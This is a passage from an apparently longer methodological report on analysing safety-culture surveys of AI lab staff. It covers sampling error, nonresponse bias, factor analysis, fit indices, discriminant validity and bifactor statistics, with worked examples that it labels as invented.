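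These intervals would be wider than necessary if the lab wanted only to describe the 119 people it employed that month, since the 57 respondents are nearly half of them. But a claim about how the lab's safety staff think should also hold after next year's hiring, and 57 people are a small sample for that claim.

Comparing subgroups is harder still. Two groups of 100 people would need factor correlations about .2 apart, such as .85 and .63, before the lab could be confident of a real difference. In small groups, some answer categories also go unused. Christiansen and colleagues dropped a planned comparison of countries because their method required every answer category to appear in every country. Only 18 percent of their samples with 100 people per country met this condition. A group of 57 could easily have an item on which nobody ticks "strongly disagree".

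### When worried staff stay silent

All these intervals cover only random sampling error, not the error that arises when people choose whether to answer, which a larger sample does not reduce.

Suppose a lab has 1,250 employees, and the factors for leadership commitment and willingness to delay correlate .85 among all of them. The 250 who think worst of their leaders don't respond, for fear of being identified. The other 1,000 do, so the response rate is 80 percent, which would look excellent, but the responses are missing one end of the range of opinion about leaders.

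The narrower range of opinions lowers the correlations, as it would in a survey run from outside the lab. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the variance of the leadership factor falls by about 42 percent. The correlation between the two scores falls from .68 to about .56, and the factor correlation from .85 to about .78. With 1,000 respondents, the interval for the factor correlation is roughly .72 to .84, which is narrow but excludes the true value of .85.

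The lab would conclude that its staff distinguish leadership from delay more clearly than they do. It would also overestimate how much they trust the leaders by about a third of a standard deviation. A random sample of 200 people who all answered would give a wider interval but probably more accurate results.

Selection can also push correlations up. If the 40 percent of employees with middling views did not answer, leaving only enthusiasts and critics, the factor correlation would rise from .85 to about .90. A lab cannot tell from its response rate alone whether selection has raised or lowered its correlations. It can compare respondents with the staff list by division and length of service, and compare people who answered at once with those who needed a reminder. Neither check is conclusive, because an engineer who fears retaliation may match her colleagues in division and length of service.

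A lab can reduce the fear by having an outside body hold the answers and by refusing to report results for small groups. But it needs to know each respondent's team to allow for clustering, and questions about team, seniority and length of service could identify people within a group of 119. Putting a team code in each person's survey link would avoid asking for their team, but staff who found out would have good reason to distrust the next survey. Asking only for a broad division is probably better, though it makes the allowance for clustering rougher. Few of the FAA's aviation safety staff answered its 2019 survey, so getting more respondents may be worth losing some information about teams.

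### Getting more from a small sample

The easiest way for a lab with few respondents to narrow its intervals is to measure fewer dimensions with more items each. A lab that expects 100 respondents could split its 20 items between leadership commitment and willingness to delay. On the earlier assumptions, it would get the same interval as 200 people answering five items per dimension. But it would learn nothing about psychological safety or deference to expertise.

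MacCallum and colleagues warn that adding items weakly related to the factor makes the results worse. Ten good, clearly different statements about delay may also be hard to write. *CFA best practices*, a researcher's notes on the subject, cites a 2020 simulation by Koran in which the best number of items was higher when loadings were weak. So a lab whose pilot items load about .5 has the most to gain from extra items, while one whose items load .8 could stop at four or five.

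A lab with about 200 respondents should not copy the longest form of Akben and Coyne's leadership questionnaire, which has 17 dimensions with only three items each.

Labs could also pool their answers. A single lab with 100 respondents would have an interval of .72 to .98, while four such labs pooled would have one of .78 to .92. Pooling assumes that every lab has the same factor structure, which Coyle and colleagues' results from two Australian organisations give reason to doubt. The analyst would also need to subtract each lab's average from its employees' answers, so that differences between labs do not add to the correlations. The pooled data would then describe only how people within labs differ, since there are too few labs to analyse differences between them in this way.

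A lab could also use a planned missing design, in which each person answers a random subset of the items, as the FAA's survey allows. For example, it could ask each person the five delay items and two of the other three sets, chosen at random, for a total of 15 items instead of 20. Of 400 respondents, all would answer the delay items, about 267 would also answer the leadership items, and about 133 would answer both the leadership and the deference items. The lab's estimates would be most precise for delay and less precise for the other sets.

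Factor analysis software can use every answer a person gives, so the loss is smaller than these counts suggest. But every pair of items must appear together for some respondents. If half the staff got only the psychological safety items and the other half only the deference items, the lab could not directly estimate the correlation between the two sets. Newsom recommends more than 400 respondents for one common way of handling missing answers when the data are not normally distributed. On that advice, giving each person only some of the items suits a long survey at a large lab, while a lab with 150 respondents would do better to cut the items it needs least.

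Repeating the survey adds answers, but many come from the same people. If 200 employees answer twice and their two scores correlate .6, the design effect for an average score is 1.6, so the 400 answers give about as much information as 250 independent ones. Matching each person's answers across waves requires a personal code, which may deter some of the staff whose views matter most. Without matching, the analyst can still test the first year's structure on the second year's answers, as Ginsburg and colleagues did. This is probably the best use of a second wave, although a change in structure could mean either that the first result was a fluke or that the culture has changed.

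Another option is to give the analysis some information before anyone answers the survey. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, had a language model paraphrase each item and measured how similar the items were in meaning. They used these similarities to set prior expectations about the loadings, then updated them with the respondents' answers. With 50 respondents, they estimated loadings as precisely as a conventional analysis did with 70 to 82. They tested the method on a survey of 617 people connected with industrial parks and on two public surveys. In the public surveys, the loadings were also more accurate.

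This method would help an AI lab least with its most important question, whether leadership and delay are one dimension or two. The answer depends mainly on the correlation between the factors, but the extra information concerns the loadings. Feng and colleagues also build the researcher's own assignment of items to factors into the expectations, so the method assumes part of the structure that a lab wants to test. They warn that a strong expectation can make an estimate more precise without making it correct. Even if a lab's employees did not distinguish leadership from delay, similar wording within each set of items would produce expectations that favor two separate factors.

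## Running the analysis and comparing models

After the survey, a lab has to clean the answers, explore them and test the factor structures it wrote down beforehand. The order matters because an error at one step distorts the later ones. For example, careless answers can make separate dimensions look like one, and the model may still fit well.

### Careless answers

Respondents who tick the same box all the way down without reading the questions can inflate the correlation between factors. Suppose 10 percent of respondents do this, some always ticking "agree" and some always "neutral", and that as a group their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's. Every pair of items correlates perfectly among these people. If the careful respondents' items correlate .49 within a dimension and .245 between dimensions, the correlations in the whole sample are .9 × .49 + .1 = .54 and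 .9 × .245 + .1 = .32. With equal loadings, the factor correlation is the between-dimension correlation divided by the within-dimension correlation, so it rises from .50 to .59.

The usual signs of careless answering are long runs of identical answers, a very short completion time and a wrong response to a check item such as "Please tick 'disagree' for this one". None of these is proof of carelessness. All twelve illustrative items describe the lab favourably, for example, so a contented employee could honestly tick "agree" twelve times. A cautious rule would remove only people who show two of the signs. The lab should write the rule down before the survey and report its main results with and without those people. If it has promised not to collect metadata, it can't use completion times.

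In *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument*, Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues (2026) removed only two of 674 questionnaires from Swiss home care workers. One was less than 80 percent complete, and the other had "Does not apply or don't know" ticked for every safety culture item. These criteria would not exclude someone who ticked "agree" throughout.

### Five boxes are not a ruler

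Ordinal factor analysis allows the step from "neutral" to "agree" to differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". It assumes that each person has an unobserved, continuous opinion, and that four thresholds divide the range of opinion into the five response options. The software estimates the thresholds from the share of people who choose each option, then estimates how the underlying opinions correlate. These polychoric correlations are usually higher than ordinary ones, especially when answers bunch at one end of the scale. The analyst fits the factor model to them, often with a weighted least squares method called WLSMV.

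The method works poorly when few respondents choose a response category. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated about six million surveys and had to redraw 7 percent of them because an item had fewer than five answers in some category. This also happens in real safety surveys. In Martins and colleagues' survey of 672 people, two items had no answers in the lowest category. A lab with 200 respondents will often have to merge the two lowest categories.

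### How many factors?

Twenty standardised items have a total variance of 20. Principal components analysis divides this variance among 20 components, each a weighted sum of the items, and a component's eigenvalue is the variance it accounts for. A common rule is to keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single item. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023) call this rule outdated in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*. They note that most exploratory analyses still use it or a similar rule, although simulations have repeatedly found such rules inaccurate.

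The rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 fails because chance alone can produce them. If 200 people answered 20 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.6, and the rule would keep eight to ten factors even though none exist.

Parallel analysis uses this noise as the benchmark:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real answers.
2. Create several hundred random datasets with the same number of people and items, for example by shuffling each item's answers among respondents, which destroys any relation between items.
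3. Average the largest eigenvalue across the random datasets, then the second largest, and so on. A stricter version uses the 95th percentile instead of the average.
4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds its random counterpart.

The table compares approximate noise values for 200 respondents with the true eigenvalues of a 20-item survey with four factors, where every item loads .7. Eigenvalues from a real sample would scatter around the true values.

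| Eigenvalue | Random answers | Four factors correlating .5 | Four factors correlating .85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.7 | .88 |
| Third | 1.4 | 1.7 | .88 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 1.7 | .88 |

When the factors correlate at .5, all four stand out from the noise, though not by much. When they correlate at .85, only the first does, and parallel analysis would suggest one factor although the survey measures four. More respondents would not help, because even in a very large sample the noise eigenvalues fall only to 1, which is still above the other three factors' eigenvalues of .88. With these loadings, the standard version of parallel analysis cannot find four factors that all correlate above .80.

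Safety surveys in older industries often produced correlations this high, so a lab should treat a one-factor result as weak evidence against its four dimensions. It should still run the analysis, because finding two or more factors would be much stronger evidence that the answers reflect more than a general opinion of the lab.

### Rotation

Exploratory factor analysis then estimates how strongly every item loads on every factor. With more than one factor, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Rotation selects one of these sets, usually the one that comes closest to having each item load strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic*, give loadings above .60 and below .30 as examples of strong and weak.

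Some rotations, such as varimax, also force the factors to be uncorrelated, which would badly distort the results of a safety culture survey. Suppose leadership commitment and willingness to delay correlate .85, and each item loads .7 on its own factor and zero on the other. An uncorrelated rotation that treats the two sets of items alike would report loadings of about .61 and .34, so every item would seem to measure both dimensions. An oblique rotation, such as oblimin, lets the factors correlate and can recover the .7 and the zero. A lab risks little by choosing an oblique rotation, because it can also show that factors are uncorrelated.

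The exploratory results may suggest a structure that nobody specified in advance, and the lab would then have to test it on new answers. If the lab has answers from a pilot or an earlier year, it can explore those instead and test any new model on the current survey.

### Counting what each model estimates

Confirmatory factor analysis tests each prepared model. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of item variances and covariances minus the number of parameters it estimates. Twenty items have 20 variances and 190 covariances, for a total of 210. A one-factor model has 40 parameters (20 loadings and 20 unique variances), which leaves 170 degrees of freedom. The model with four correlated factors has 46 parameters and 164 degrees of freedom. A bifactor model has 60 parameters (20 loadings on the general factor, 20 on the specific factors and 20 unique variances) and 150 degrees of freedom.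 An ordinal analysis also estimates thresholds, but the degrees of freedom are the same.

Readers can use this count to check which model a published study fitted. Martins and colleagues describe a second-order model in which the 13 dimensions may also correlate with each other, and report 1,261 degrees of freedom. Their 52 items give 1,378 variances and covariances, so the model had 117 parameters. A second-order model has that number (52 loadings, 52 unique variances and 13 second-order loadings), while 13 freely correlated factors would need 182. They therefore fitted a model in which one broad factor explains all the correlations between dimensions.

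### Four fit indices

All the common fit indices are based on the gap between the model's predicted correlations and the observed ones. Three of them use the χ² statistic, which grows with that gap and with the number of respondents. If the model is exactly true, χ² equals the degrees of freedom (df) on average. No model of a real survey is exactly true, so with enough respondents the χ² test rejects any model. The fit indices instead measure how wrong the model is.

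The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess of χ² over its expected value, per degree of freedom and per respondent:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (N − 1))],

where N is the number of respondents. It is zero if χ² is smaller than df. For Martins and colleagues' model, χ² was 3,802 with 672 respondents, so the RMSEA is √[2,541 ÷ (1,261 × 671)] = .055, as they report.

The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compare the model with an independence model, which assumes that no two items are related. With a subscript 0 for the independence model,

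CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀)

TLI = (χ²₀ ÷ df₀ − χ² ÷ df) ÷ (χ²₀ ÷ df₀ − 1).

The CFI is the share of the independence model's misfit that the lab's model removes, and by convention it stays between 0 and 1. The TLI makes a similar comparison using χ² per degree of freedom, so it penalises models that add many parameters for a small gain in fit. It can slightly exceed 1.

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical size of the errors in the predicted correlations:

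SRMR = √(sum of squared errors ÷ 210) for a 20-item survey.

Each error is an observed correlation minus the predicted one, and the total of 210 includes the variances. Goretzko and colleagues cite evidence that the SRMR is more sensitive to wrong correlations between factors, and the RMSEA to wrong loadings. Wrongly merging two dimensions might therefore show up first in the SRMR, and assigning an item to the wrong dimension might show up first in the RMSEA.

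### Why the usual cutoffs do not carry over

Most researchers judge these numbers by cutoffs from a 1999 simulation study by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler: at least .95 for the CFI and TLI, at most .06 for the RMSEA and at most .08 for the SRMR. According to Boivin and colleagues, Hu and Bentler simulated surveys with three correlated factors, five items per factor and loadings between .70 and .80. The 20-item lab survey is similar if its loadings reach .7. If they are nearer .5, or if the lab tests one dimension at a time, the cutoffs are much less relevant to its data.

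Groskurth and colleagues calculated the CFI cutoff that would wrongly reject a correct model only 5 percent of the time. For one factor with six items and 200 respondents, the cutoff was .813 when the items loaded .40 and .979 when they loaded .80. A fixed cutoff of .95 would therefore often reject a correct model when items are weak and be too lenient when they are strong.

Weak items also make a model's errors harder to detect. Suppose a model merges two dimensions that actually correlate at .85. If all items load at .8, items correlate at .64 within a dimension and .54 between dimensions, and the merged model cannot reproduce that gap of about .10. If they load at .4, the correlations are .16 and .14, and the gap nearly disappears. A lab with the weaker items would report a better RMSEA and SRMR than a lab with the stronger ones, even though both made the same mistake.

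### Cutoffs made for one model

In *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, McNeish and Wolf proposed simulating cutoffs for each model instead. As Boivin and colleagues describe the procedure, the software takes the lab's estimated loadings, factor correlations and sample size, then adds a deliberate mistake by giving the item with the weakest loading a second loading, of the same size or a little smaller if necessary, on the most reliable of the other factors. It generates 500 datasets from this altered model, fits the lab's original model to each, and records the fit. It then does the same with 500 datasets for which the original model is exactly right. A cutoff is a value that rejects the original model for at least 95 percent of the first set of datasets and at most 5 percent of the second. For a model with four factors, the software repeats this with two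 and three mistakes, so the lab learns roughly how bad its misfit is.

Simulated cutoffs are often stricter than the usual fixed ones. Goretzko and colleagues calculated them for published models from 34 studies and found averages of .973 for the CFI and .053 for the RMSEA. Only about 14 percent of the models passed each cutoff. Boivin and colleagues applied the method to a 13-item scale on academic goals, which mostly met the fixed cutoffs but missed the simulated ones. Simulated cutoffs can also be more lenient. In *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, a study of two relationship questionnaires, the models had mixed fit by the fixed cutoffs and good fit by the simulated ones.

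Tailored cutoffs can fail when the sample is small and the items are unreliable, because the right and wrong models can then produce overlapping fit values that no cutoff separates. Goretzko and colleagues think these cutoffs work reasonably well only with about 300 to 700 respondents. The standard simulation also uses a missed cross-loading as the mistake, whereas an AI lab's main worry may be that leadership commitment and willingness to delay are a single dimension. To check this, the lab could generate some datasets in which the two correlate at 1 and others in which they correlate at .85, then fit the merged model to both.

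A later version of the method covers categorical answers, and *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models* (McNeish and Wolf, 2024) extends the method to other kinds of model. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* used this extension for a 30-item bifactor model, though it gives no cutoffs for the SRMR. The free software package for these methods, dynamic, may take some effort to install because CRAN, the main repository for R packages, removed it in November 2025. According to R Observatory, the package's maintainers had not corrected problems. A lab should therefore record which version it used.

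### An invented comparison

Suppose 400 employees answer the 20-item survey. The lab fits the structures it wrote down, the second-order and bifactor models, and a model that merges leadership with delay. The χ² and SRMR values below are invented, and the other indices are calculated from the formulas. The independence model has a χ² of 3,350 with 190 degrees of freedom.

| Model | Parameters | df | χ² | CFI | TLI | RMSEA | SRMR |
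|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 40 | 170 | 905 | .767 | .740 | .104 | .083 |
| Psychological safety outside culture | 41 | 169 | 632 | .853 | .835 | .083 | .067 |
| Lab and team factors | 41 | 169 | 590 | .867 | .850 | .079 | .060 |
| Leadership and delay merged | 43 | 167 | 325 | .950 | .943 | .049 | .040 |
| Leadership drives the rest | 43 | 167 | 282 | .964 | .959 | .042 | .048 |
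| Second-order | 44 | 166 | 271 | .967 | .962 | .040 | .042 |
| Four correlated factors | 46 | 164 | 262 | .969 | .964 | .039 | .036 |
| Bifactor | 60 | 150 | 214 | .980 | .974 | .033 | .032 |

The first three models fit badly, so the lab can discard them. The merged model is more likely to mislead because it meets the usual cutoffs for the CFI, RMSEA and SRMR, and nearly meets the TLI cutoff. A lab that fitted only this model could report, with apparently good support, that its staff do not distinguish leadership from delay.

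The merged model fits significantly worse than the four-factor model, however. Merging leadership and delay removes three parameters but raises χ² by 63. If they were one dimension, χ² would rise by about 3 on average and by more than 7.8 only 5 percent of the time. The lab can therefore reject the merged model, though it should use a version of the test adjusted for ordinal answers and for similar answers within teams. Rejection shows that the correlation between the two dimensions is below 1, but not whether it is below the lab's threshold for merging them.

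The second-order model saves two parameters and raises χ² by 9, which is more than chance usually produces (the 5 percent limit is 6.0). But the CFI falls by only .002, and a lab could reasonably describe its results with either model. The model in which leadership drives the rest is a second-order model whose broad factor is identical to leadership commitment. This restriction saves one more parameter but raises χ² by another 11, so these data give some reason to doubt it.

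The bifactor model has the best value in every column, but it also has 14 more parameters than the four-factor model, and extra parameters nearly always improve fit. Neither model is a restricted version of the other, so the χ² difference test does not apply. If the lab estimates both by maximum likelihood, which treats the answers as continuous, it can use the Bayesian information criterion. This adds a penalty of ln N to χ² for each parameter, or about 6 with 400 respondents. The bifactor model's χ² is 48 points lower, but its penalty is 84 points higher, so the four-factor model does better on this criterion. Akaike's information criterion, which is also common, adds only 2 per parameter, and the bifactor model does better on it. Because the two criteria can disagree, the lab should choose one before it sees the answers. Even if the bifactor model did clearly better, that would not establish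 how much the general factor matters, which depends on its loadings.

### Small cross-loadings

All these models except the bifactor allow each item to load on only one factor. Goretzko and colleagues found the same restriction in 91 percent of 1,011 models published in one assessment journal between 2015 and 2020. This restriction is often too strict. For example, an item on whether leaders give safety teams enough computing power might also slightly reflect whether the lab is willing to wait for them.

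If a model sets a leadership item's small loading on the delay factor to zero, it can account for the item's extra correlation with the delay items only by raising the correlation between the factors. Suppose all five leadership items load .6 on leadership and .2 on delay, the delay items load .7 on delay, and the factors correlate .5. A leadership item and a delay item then correlate .7 × (.6 × .5 + .2) = .35, while two leadership items correlate .52. A model without cross-loadings would give each leadership item a loading of √.52, or about .72, and would need a factor correlation of .35 ÷ (.72 × .7), or about .69, instead of .5.

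Groskurth and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. When the true factor correlation was .30, ignoring cross-loadings in 17 percent of the items raised the typical estimate to .46, and ignoring them in 33 percent raised it to .54. Fit indices also tended to look better as the proportion of ignored cross-loadings grew, because the inflated correlation compensated for the error. Some of the very high correlations between safety culture dimensions in nuclear power and hospitals may therefore be partly artefacts of ignored cross-loadings.

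Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) is one remedy. The analyst still assigns items to factors in advance, but the model also estimates each item's loadings on the other factors, and the rotation keeps these as close to zero as the data allow. If the correlation between the leadership and delay factors is .85 in a confirmatory model and .70 in ESEM, the confirmatory model probably overstated it.

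For 20 items and four factors, ESEM estimates 94 parameters, more than twice as many as the confirmatory model, and leaves 116 degrees of freedom. With 200 respondents, the extra loadings would be imprecise, and some would look important by chance. ESEM also cannot correct for a badly written scale. In the example, every leadership item cross-loads to the same extent, so the model without cross-loadings reproduces all the correlations exactly, and no analysis can distinguish the two models. Each dimension needs at least a few items that clearly measure nothing else.

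A lab with a small sample could instead allow only the cross-loadings it expected. The obvious candidate is the item on asking one's team to postpone a launch, which could also load on willingness to delay. This would add only one parameter.

### Common failures and their signs

Dropping items until the fit improves is probably the most common mistake. With 200 respondents and 20 items, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs of items will have correlations between their unique parts larger than .14 in either direction by chance, so an analyst will nearly always find something to remove. A final model that has fewer items than the questionnaire and hasn't been tested on new people is a warning sign, as when Siegl and colleagues cut items from the British nuclear inventory after its second survey.

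Removing items can also change what the survey measures. Martins and colleagues dropped four items and refitted the model to data from the same 672 people. One of the four asked whether staff are afraid to ask questions when something seems wrong, which is central to psychological safety. They had statistical reasons, including low loadings, but a lab might badly need that item. They did keep two items on following procedures, despite a reliability of only .39, because their experts considered the topic important.

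Naming the factors after seeing the loadings is harder to detect. An exploratory analysis might group an item about computing power with one about launch dates and one about a team lead who changes plans, and the analyst might call the result "responsiveness". An analyst could find a name like this for almost any three favourable statements about a workplace. Readers have reason to be suspicious when a report defines its dimensions only after presenting the loadings. The lab can check a name by showing a few employees the items without it and asking what the items have in common.

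Some labs will want to explore the structure on half the sample and confirm it on the other half. That worked for Morrow and colleagues, who had more than 1,400 people in each half, but halves of 100 are usually too small for either task. With 100 people, the noise values in parallel analysis rise to about 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, so true eigenvalues of 1.7 exceed them by little or not at all. In the confirmation half, 100 people give only a rough estimate of the factor correlations. A typical sign that the halves are too small is that their results disagree, for example when the first suggests three factors and that model does not fit the second. With 200 respondents, it is better to test the prepared models on everyone and leave new ideas for the next survey.

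Reporting fit only for the chosen model hides how close the others came. Martins and colleagues tested a model that combined management support, organisational learning and overall perceptions of safety, but kept the three separate because the fit "did not improve significantly". The main text gives no fit values for the combined model. That model has fewer parameters, so a fit that was no worse would have been a reason to choose it. The estimated overlap between the three dimensions was also large, with ratios of .87 to .92, where values below .85 indicate that two dimensions are distinct.

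A lab can guard against selective reporting by registering its models and criteria in advance. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* registered both fixed and simulated cutoffs, and distinguished complete from partial success. But partial success included indices within 0.20 of the threshold. Taken literally, that would include a CFI of .75, so the one-factor model in the invented comparison, with a CFI of .767, would qualify.

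## Deciding between one score and several

In the invented comparison, the four-factor model beat the model that merged leadership with delay, so the lab can say that its staff's answers reflect more than one factor. But it need not report four scores, because two factors can be distinct and still so closely related that separate scores give a board almost no information beyond the total. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)*, a study of a mental health questionnaire, also distinguishes between items that measure several things and subscale scores that add reliable information to the total.

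### When two factors count as distinct

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, treat two measures as distinct if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough that they plausibly measure different things. They reviewed three management and psychology journals from 2013 to 2016 and found that researchers always treated distinctness as a yes-or-no question. The most common method was to merge two factors and test whether the model fit significantly worse, as in the invented comparison.

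A significant result rules out only a correlation of exactly 1, so with enough respondents even factors that correlate .98 would test as distinct. By the approximation used for the 200-respondent example, about 430 respondents are enough to distinguish a correlation of .95 from 1, although factors that correlate .95 share 90 percent of their variance. A large lab would therefore nearly always find its dimensions distinct by this test.

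Rönkkö and Cho recommend comparing the 95 percent confidence interval for the factor correlation with set cutoffs. For positive correlations, they use the upper end of the interval.

| Upper end of the interval | Problem | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Below .80 | None found | Treat the two as distinct |
| .80 to .90 | Marginal | Discuss the overlap, but treating them as distinct is probably safe |
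| .90 to 1 | Moderate | Check earlier studies of the same scales before interpreting the results |
| 1 or more | Severe | Rethink the concepts, the items or both |

These limits come from what researchers have accepted in the past. One team saw no problem with a correlation of .78 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, while another saw a problem with one of .91. Researchers were divided on values between .8 and .9. Rönkkö and Cho would let researchers adjust the limits where theory justifies it, so a lab could choose its own, as long as it does so before the survey.

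A few hundred respondents are often too few to settle the question. In the earlier example, the upper limit of the interval for the correlation between leadership and delay was .94 with 200 respondents and .92 with 400, and both count as a moderate problem. With 200 respondents, the estimate would have to be below about .68 to get the best rating. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, when two factors truly correlated .80, the interval reached .90 in 52 percent of samples of 100 people and 23 percent of samples of 250. A poor rating may therefore reflect the sample more than the survey, so a lab should publish the interval along with the rating.

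Many researchers estimate the correlation between two factors with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between two sets of items by the average correlation within them. Rönkkö and Cho prove that this is an old correction for measurement error that assumes all items measure their factor equally well. When the three items for each factor had loadings of .9, .6 and .3, the ratio averaged .99 even though the true correlation was .90. A lab whose items differ in how well they measure their factor should take the correlation from a confirmatory factor analysis instead.

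If the correlation between two factors is too high, Rönkkö and Cho advise checking first whether the concepts overlap, then whether the model is wrong, for example because it ignores cross-loadings. If neither explains the result, the researcher needs different data. In their example, a researcher who samples only blond men and dark-haired women cannot separate hair colour from gender. Survey data from a lab that has never had to choose between safety work and a launch date have a similar problem.

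### What the total and the subscales contain

Bifactor models separate what all items share from what only one group of items shares, so they can show how much of a score comes from each source. The models are more than seventy years old, but Reise (2012) describes their revival as recent in *The Rediscovery of Bifactor Measurement Models*. Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland (2016) complain in *Evaluating bifactor models* that researchers usually stop after finding that the bifactor model fits best, without calculating the statistics that would make it useful.

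Three of these statistics matter most for choosing scores. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor:

omega hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² ÷ variance of the total score.

Subscale omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in a subscale score that comes from that subscale's specific factor:

subscale omega hierarchical = (sum of the subscale's specific loadings)² ÷ variance of the subscale score.

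Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that items have in common:

explained common variance = sum of squared general loadings ÷ sum of all squared loadings, general and specific.

Suppose each of the 20 items in the lab survey loads .6 on the general factor and .4 on the specific factor for its dimension. The unique part of each item is then 1 − .36 − .16 = .48 of its variance. When the lab adds up the 20 answers, the variance of the total has three sources:

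- general factor: (20 × .6)² = 144
- four specific factors: 4 × (5 × .4)² = 16
- unique parts: 20 × .48 = 9.6

These add up to 169.6, so omega hierarchical is 144 ÷ 169.6, or .85. Explained common variance is only .69, because 20 × .36 = 7.2 of the 10.4 units of common variance are general. Omega hierarchical is higher because, when the items are summed, the general factor accumulates over all 20 of them and each specific factor over only five.

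For a single subscale, such as willingness to delay, the general factor contributes (5 × .6)² = 9 to the score's variance, the specific factor (5 × .4)² = 4 and the unique parts 2.4. Subscale omega hierarchical is therefore 4 ÷ 15.4, or 26 percent. The general factor accounts for 58 percent of the variance, and the remaining 16 percent is noise.

The same loadings imply that the four dimensions are distinct, although the total score mostly measures what they have in common. Two items correlate .52 if they belong to the same dimension and .36 if they don't, so the factor correlation is .36 ÷ .52, or .69. With 200 respondents, its interval would run from about .58 to .80, well below 1.

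Researchers disagree on how high these statistics should be. As rules of thumb, *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* treats an omega hierarchical of at least .80 and an explained common variance of at least .70 as signs that one score is enough. *Validation of a general subjective well-being factor using Classical Test Theory* takes an omega hierarchical above .50 as evidence of a broad general trait. The invented survey narrowly fails the first standard and easily passes the second. The Croatian study, *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare* (Mesarić, Šimić and colleagues, 2020), advised against raw subscale scores even though the general factor explained only 42 percent of the common variance. Because explained common variance is an estimate, a lab should give an interval for it. Raykov and Bluemke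 (2021) offer a method for an index of this kind in *Examining Multidimensional Measuring Instruments for Proximity to Unidimensional Structure*.

### When a subscale beats the total

The 26 percent figure doesn't settle whether a lab should report subscales, though it makes them look nearly worthless. It may be more useful to ask whether the score on the five delay items or the score on all 20 items is the better guide to an employee's view of the lab's willingness to delay. The table compares the two scores at several factor correlations. Throughout, every item has .48 unique variance and all four factors correlate equally, so explained common variance equals the factor correlation.

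| Factor correlation | Omega hierarchical | Subscale omega hierarchical | Variance in views on delay captured by the delay score | Captured by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .75 | .42 | 84% | 58% |
| .69 | .85 | .26 | 84% | 73% |
| .85 | .91 | .13 | 84% | 84% |
| .95 | .94 | .04 | 84% | 92% |

In the worked example, the delay score is clearly a better measure of delay than the total score, although the total has an omega hierarchical of .85. The two scores are equally good when the factor correlation is .85. Above that, the total measures delay better, because the other 15 items reduce noise more than they add variance unrelated to delay.

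The break-even point depends on the number of items, and rises to about .92 with ten items per dimension. If a lab whose factors correlate at .69 kept only one item on delay, that item would explain 52 percent of the variance in views on delay, while the total score would explain 60 percent. A lab that wants to report a dimension separately needs enough items on it for its score to measure that dimension better than the total does.

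### Why bifactor models fit even when they are wrong

All these percentages assume that the bifactor model is right, and good fit is weak evidence that it is. A model with four factors that all correlate .69 with each other, and items that load .72 on their factors, produces exactly the same 190 item correlations as the worked example. No fit index could distinguish the two models, even though only the bifactor model has a general factor that directly affects every answer.

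The bifactor model can also absorb errors because it lets the ratio of general to specific loadings vary among items in the same group. In a second-order model, that ratio is the same for every item in a group, because the broad factor affects an item only through its group factor. If the group factor loads .8 on the broad factor, an item that loads .7 on the group factor has a general loading of .56 and a specific loading of .42, and an item that loads .5 has loadings of .40 and .30.

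If the item on asking one's team to postpone a launch also partly measures willingness to delay, a bifactor model can raise the item's loading on the general factor and lower its loading on psychological safety. This brings its predicted correlations with the delay items closer to the observed ones, which improves the fit but hides the cross-loading.

A general factor can also come from differences between groups of people. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher simulated people in 250 clusters, such as schools or companies. People within a cluster differed on four correlated factors, and the clusters differed on one overall factor. When the researchers fitted a bifactor model that ignored the clusters, a substantial general factor appeared. Loadings averaged .59 on the general factor and .54 on the specific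 factors when the four factors correlated .35 within clusters and 30 percent of the variance in answers was between clusters.

Clustering explains only part of that general factor. Even without clusters, four factors that correlate .35 produce general loadings of .47 and specific loadings of .64, because equally correlated factors can always be written in bifactor form. Clustering would probably have a smaller effect at a lab. If teams had the ICC of .15 assumed earlier and differed only in how favourably they saw safety overall, factors that correlate .50 among teammates would show an explained common variance of about .58 instead of .50.

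Strauss and Preacher found a similar pattern in the mathematics and science scores of 8,074 American eighth-graders at 211 schools. Without separating differences between schools from differences between pupils, they got an omega hierarchical of .93 and an explained common variance of .88, which would easily justify a single score. When they separated the two levels, mathematics and science correlated .99 between schools, but they kept the two subjects as separate factors among pupils.

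A model that fits badly can still produce a high omega hierarchical. In *Psychometric Properties of a Cultural Adapted Version*, a study of a questionnaire on adolescents' identity in Panama, omega hierarchical was .91 and explained common variance was .73, but the CFI was only .77. The first two statistics describe the answers as the model represents them, so a lab should check the model's fit first. It should also calculate them from more than one plausible model, for example by converting the second-order model's loadings as above.

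### The case for one score

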